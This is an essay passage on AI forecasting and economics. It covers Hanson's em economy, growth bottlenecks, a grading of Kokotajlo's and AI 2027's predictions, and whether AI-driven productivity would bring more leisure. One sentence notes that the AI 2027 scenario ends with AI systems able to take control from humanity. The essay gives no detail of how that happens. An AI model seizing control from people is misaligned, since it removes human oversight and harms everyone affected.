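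World3 left out prices, and so omitted one of the main ways people adapt to scarcity. Hanson pays close attention to prices but gives political resistance too small a role. He accepts that strong global coordination could restrict copying and keep wages up, but he thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage. His forecast that most ems would live in a few hot, dense cities weakens that argument, because inspectors would have an easier job if ems were concentrated this way. They would still need the governments of those places to cooperate.

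Physical bottlenecks are a more immediate problem. Caplan thinks there are so many physical and political bottlenecks that the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month. His forecast is as unproven as Hanson's forecast of doubling within weeks, but an economy that doubles monthly grows 4,096-fold in a year, so any essential input that takes years to expand would prevent that growth.

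Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do most of the work people do. Computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be very hard. If AI workers multiply faster than the equipment they need, each extra worker adds less output and wages fall. This supports Hanson's forecast of low wages but counts against his forecast of growth, because he assumes that factories can make everything else as quickly as they make workers.

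Justified Posteriors, an economics podcast, discusses a model by Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu in which output and wages level off even as the amount of AI grows without limit. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. A simple formula has the same property:

$$Y = \frac{2}{1/I + 1/P}$$

Here *I* is the amount of intelligence, *P* is the amount of physical capacity, and output *Y* is 1 when both are 1. If intelligence increases tenfold and physical capacity stays the same, output rises to 1.8. Even with unlimited intelligence, it never exceeds 2. Hanson would reply that physical capacity will not stay the same, because ems will build more of it. So the disagreement is about how fast ems could build mines, power stations and factories, and a general theory of growth cannot settle that.

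### Language models came first

Hanson's forecast is about a world in which ems are the first cheap form of human-level AI. He expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human level when ems arrived, partly because AI researchers he met told him their fields had covered only 5 to 10 per cent of the distance in twenty years. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Alexander objected that larger published surveys of AI researchers gave much earlier dates, and that Hanson had not asked any neuroscientists when brain scanning would be ready. He added that engineers usually build a technology before they understand its biological equivalent, as when they made cars by studying engines rather than muscles.

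By 2026 Alexander's objections looked strong. Language models were writing software and doing research on the web, while nobody had emulated a human brain. In 2024 neuroscientists published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but a human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. Hanson's claim has not strictly failed, because "halfway to human level" has no agreed measure, but it now seems unlikely that ems will come first.

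In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson raised his "unconditional" estimate that *The Age of Em* would be a useful guide from 5 per cent to 80. He argued that other AI would improve gradually, through many separate advances, and would leave plenty of jobs for ems whenever they arrived. However, his claim concerns the period after ems become as cheap as the median human worker. If they never do, the claim can't fail, so the 80 per cent is still conditional. He also left open how long this period would last and what share of world income ems would earn.

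He was partly right about how AI would develop. Several rival companies have improved language models step by step, and no single team has invented a system that does everything. This counts against the sudden breakthrough that he called "pretty crazy", but it does not make ems more likely to come first.

A conditional forecast can be worth having even if its premise is improbable. Cities plan for floods that have a one in a hundred chance of happening in a given year, and Cochrane advised people to prepare for events according to how painful they would be as well as how likely. The defence works best when the plan is also useful for similar events. Some of Hanson's reasoning passes this test:

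| Hanson's prediction | Main reason | Does the reason apply to language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Wages near the cost of computing | Firms can copy a trained worker | Yes, for human wages in work that AI does equally well |
| 12-hour days | Firms copy people who like working | No, because a program needs no rest |
| Economy doubles in weeks | Factories make workers as fast as machines | Partly, but physical bottlenecks remain |
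| A few dense cities | Fast human minds want to meet without delay | Hardly, because companies often build data centres where power is cheap |
| Humans live on their investments | Ems replace them in every job | Only if AI can do nearly every job |

The economics of copying is the part of Hanson's work that best applies to a society built on language models. His chapters on friendship, romance, religion and ageing are of little use there because they depend on workers having human minds.

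### Forecasts that people can already grade

Some AI scenarios cover much shorter periods. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story describing each of the next five years. He reviewed it with the journalist Clara Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

Kokotajlo foresaw training runs that cost over $100 million, growing revenue, models that reason by writing notes to themselves, and AI assistants arriving in 2026. He overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to split Americans into groups with separate technology and online worlds, which mostly did not happen. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots, and says the actual number is already in the billions.

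This resembles the pattern in the larger samples, where forecasters did better on what a technology could do than on its social effects. But it is only one forecast, and its author, Kokotajlo, helped to grade it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander jokes that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing some errors, such as dating American limits on chip exports to mid-2024 when they began in late 2022. Alexander worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge either.

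*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a similar scenario that ends with AI systems capable of taking control from humanity. Eli Lifland said in the podcast interview AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors wanted it to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and he accepted that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), progress on the quantitative measures ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The group later put the figure nearer 75 per cent.

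A constant pace of 65 per cent would delay an event that the scenario places in December 2027, 32 months after publication:

$$\frac{32}{0.65} \approx 49 \text{ months}$$

That moves it to May 2029, or to November 2028 at 75 per cent. But in the scenario the pace rises because AI increasingly speeds up AI research, and most of this effect comes after 2025.

*Uplift*, the amount by which AI speeds up research and programming, is therefore the most important measure in the grading, and also one of the least certain. It scored only 17 per cent. In a comment on the AI newsletter Second Thoughts, someone who appears to be one of the graders wrote that this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of the level of uplift, not of how fast it was growing. The AI Futures Project says it had set its starting estimate too high, before a study by the research group METR found that AI tools slowed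 programmers down. But AI companies' revenue was ahead of the forecast. An average of such different results gives little indication of whether research will speed up as the scenario requires.

The group has since built both measures into its forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes separate estimates based on uplift and on revenue, which the forecasters then combine. Such regular revision is a clear improvement on most of the older forecasts.

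Other forecasts of AI progress have missed in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that the forecasters who overestimated 2025 progress on standard tests, or benchmarks, should not change their views much as a result. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts regularly, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. These findings are compatible because they concern different people and different tests.

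One or two years of data can show whether a trend is running faster or slower than expected. For example, a capability would grow eightfold in a year under a theory that it doubles every four months, but less than threefold under a theory that it doubles every eight, and a good test should detect the difference. Two years of data cannot show how governments or families will respond to machines that do most work, because those machines do not exist yet. Experts who underestimate benchmark scores also do not necessarily underestimate social change, which often lags behind technology.

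A trend line predicted working hours better than either Keynes or Kahn and Wiener did, so a rough picture of the future is not always better than none, as people who write detailed scenarios often argue it is. Kokotajlo makes a better case for scenarios when he says that writing a full story forced him to ask questions he would otherwise have missed, such as what chatbots would come to believe about themselves. He recommends using scenarios alongside ordinary forecasts with probabilities, and they seem much more useful in that role.

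### Would people take the gains from AI as leisure?

Keynes's question has returned because AI could again let people produce more with less work. A survey published in 2026 asked several groups, including economists, about the effects of AI. The median respondent in each group expected large advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5 per cent a year. In a "rapid" scenario, where AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks, experts expected growth of around 4 per cent a year. At that rate the economy would double in about 18 years, rather than the few weeks Hanson forecast.

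They also expected the share of American adults who have a job or want one to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050, with AI causing about half of the decline. If everyone shared that reduction equally by working fewer hours, the average week of 38.3 hours would shrink to

$$38.3 \times \frac{55}{62} \approx 34 \text{ hours}$$

In the forecast, most people instead work as before while millions leave the labour force, some unwillingly. An economist might count their time as leisure, but those who lost a job and want another probably would not.

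The long-run response of working hours to rising productivity suggests a similar result. In Boppart and Krusell's data, doubling productivity cuts hours by about 13 per cent. If output per hour grew by 4 per cent a year from 2026 to 2050 and people responded as they have in the past, the American work week would fall to about 32 hours. That would be a real gain in free time, but the week would still be more than twice as long as the fifteen hours Keynes predicted.

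Evidence from the first years of language models points to even less leisure. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3 per cent of their time on average, and most spent it on other tasks at work. The researchers found no significant effect on recorded hours or earnings. Wei Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied American time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. Most of those years came before modern chatbots, and exposed occupations may have changed for other reasons, but economists would expect this result if AI makes an hour of work more valuable.

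Young workers may be losing their jobs instead of working fewer hours. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by well over a tenth relative to employment in less exposed occupations. The cause is still disputed, because interest rates rose and technology firms cut back hiring over the same period.

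All this evidence concerns AI that helps people work or replaces some of them. If AI could do nearly every job more cheaply than people, they would lose little or no pay by taking an hour off, and the substitution effect that kept Keynes's grandchildren at work would mostly disappear. If they had an income from something other than work, they would be in the position of the gentlemen who probably inspired his forecast.

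Mechanize's *Life after work* argues that they would. The company wants to automate all work, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It compares the future to Qatar, with robots in place of the migrants who make up about 94 per cent of the workforce. Qatari citizens receive pensions of at least $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. Qatar does show that a whole class of people can live well on other people's work. But its citizens get these benefits because the state controls the gas revenue and chooses to share it with them, and most residents are not eligible. A country that imported its AI from foreign companies would first have to find a way to tax those companies.
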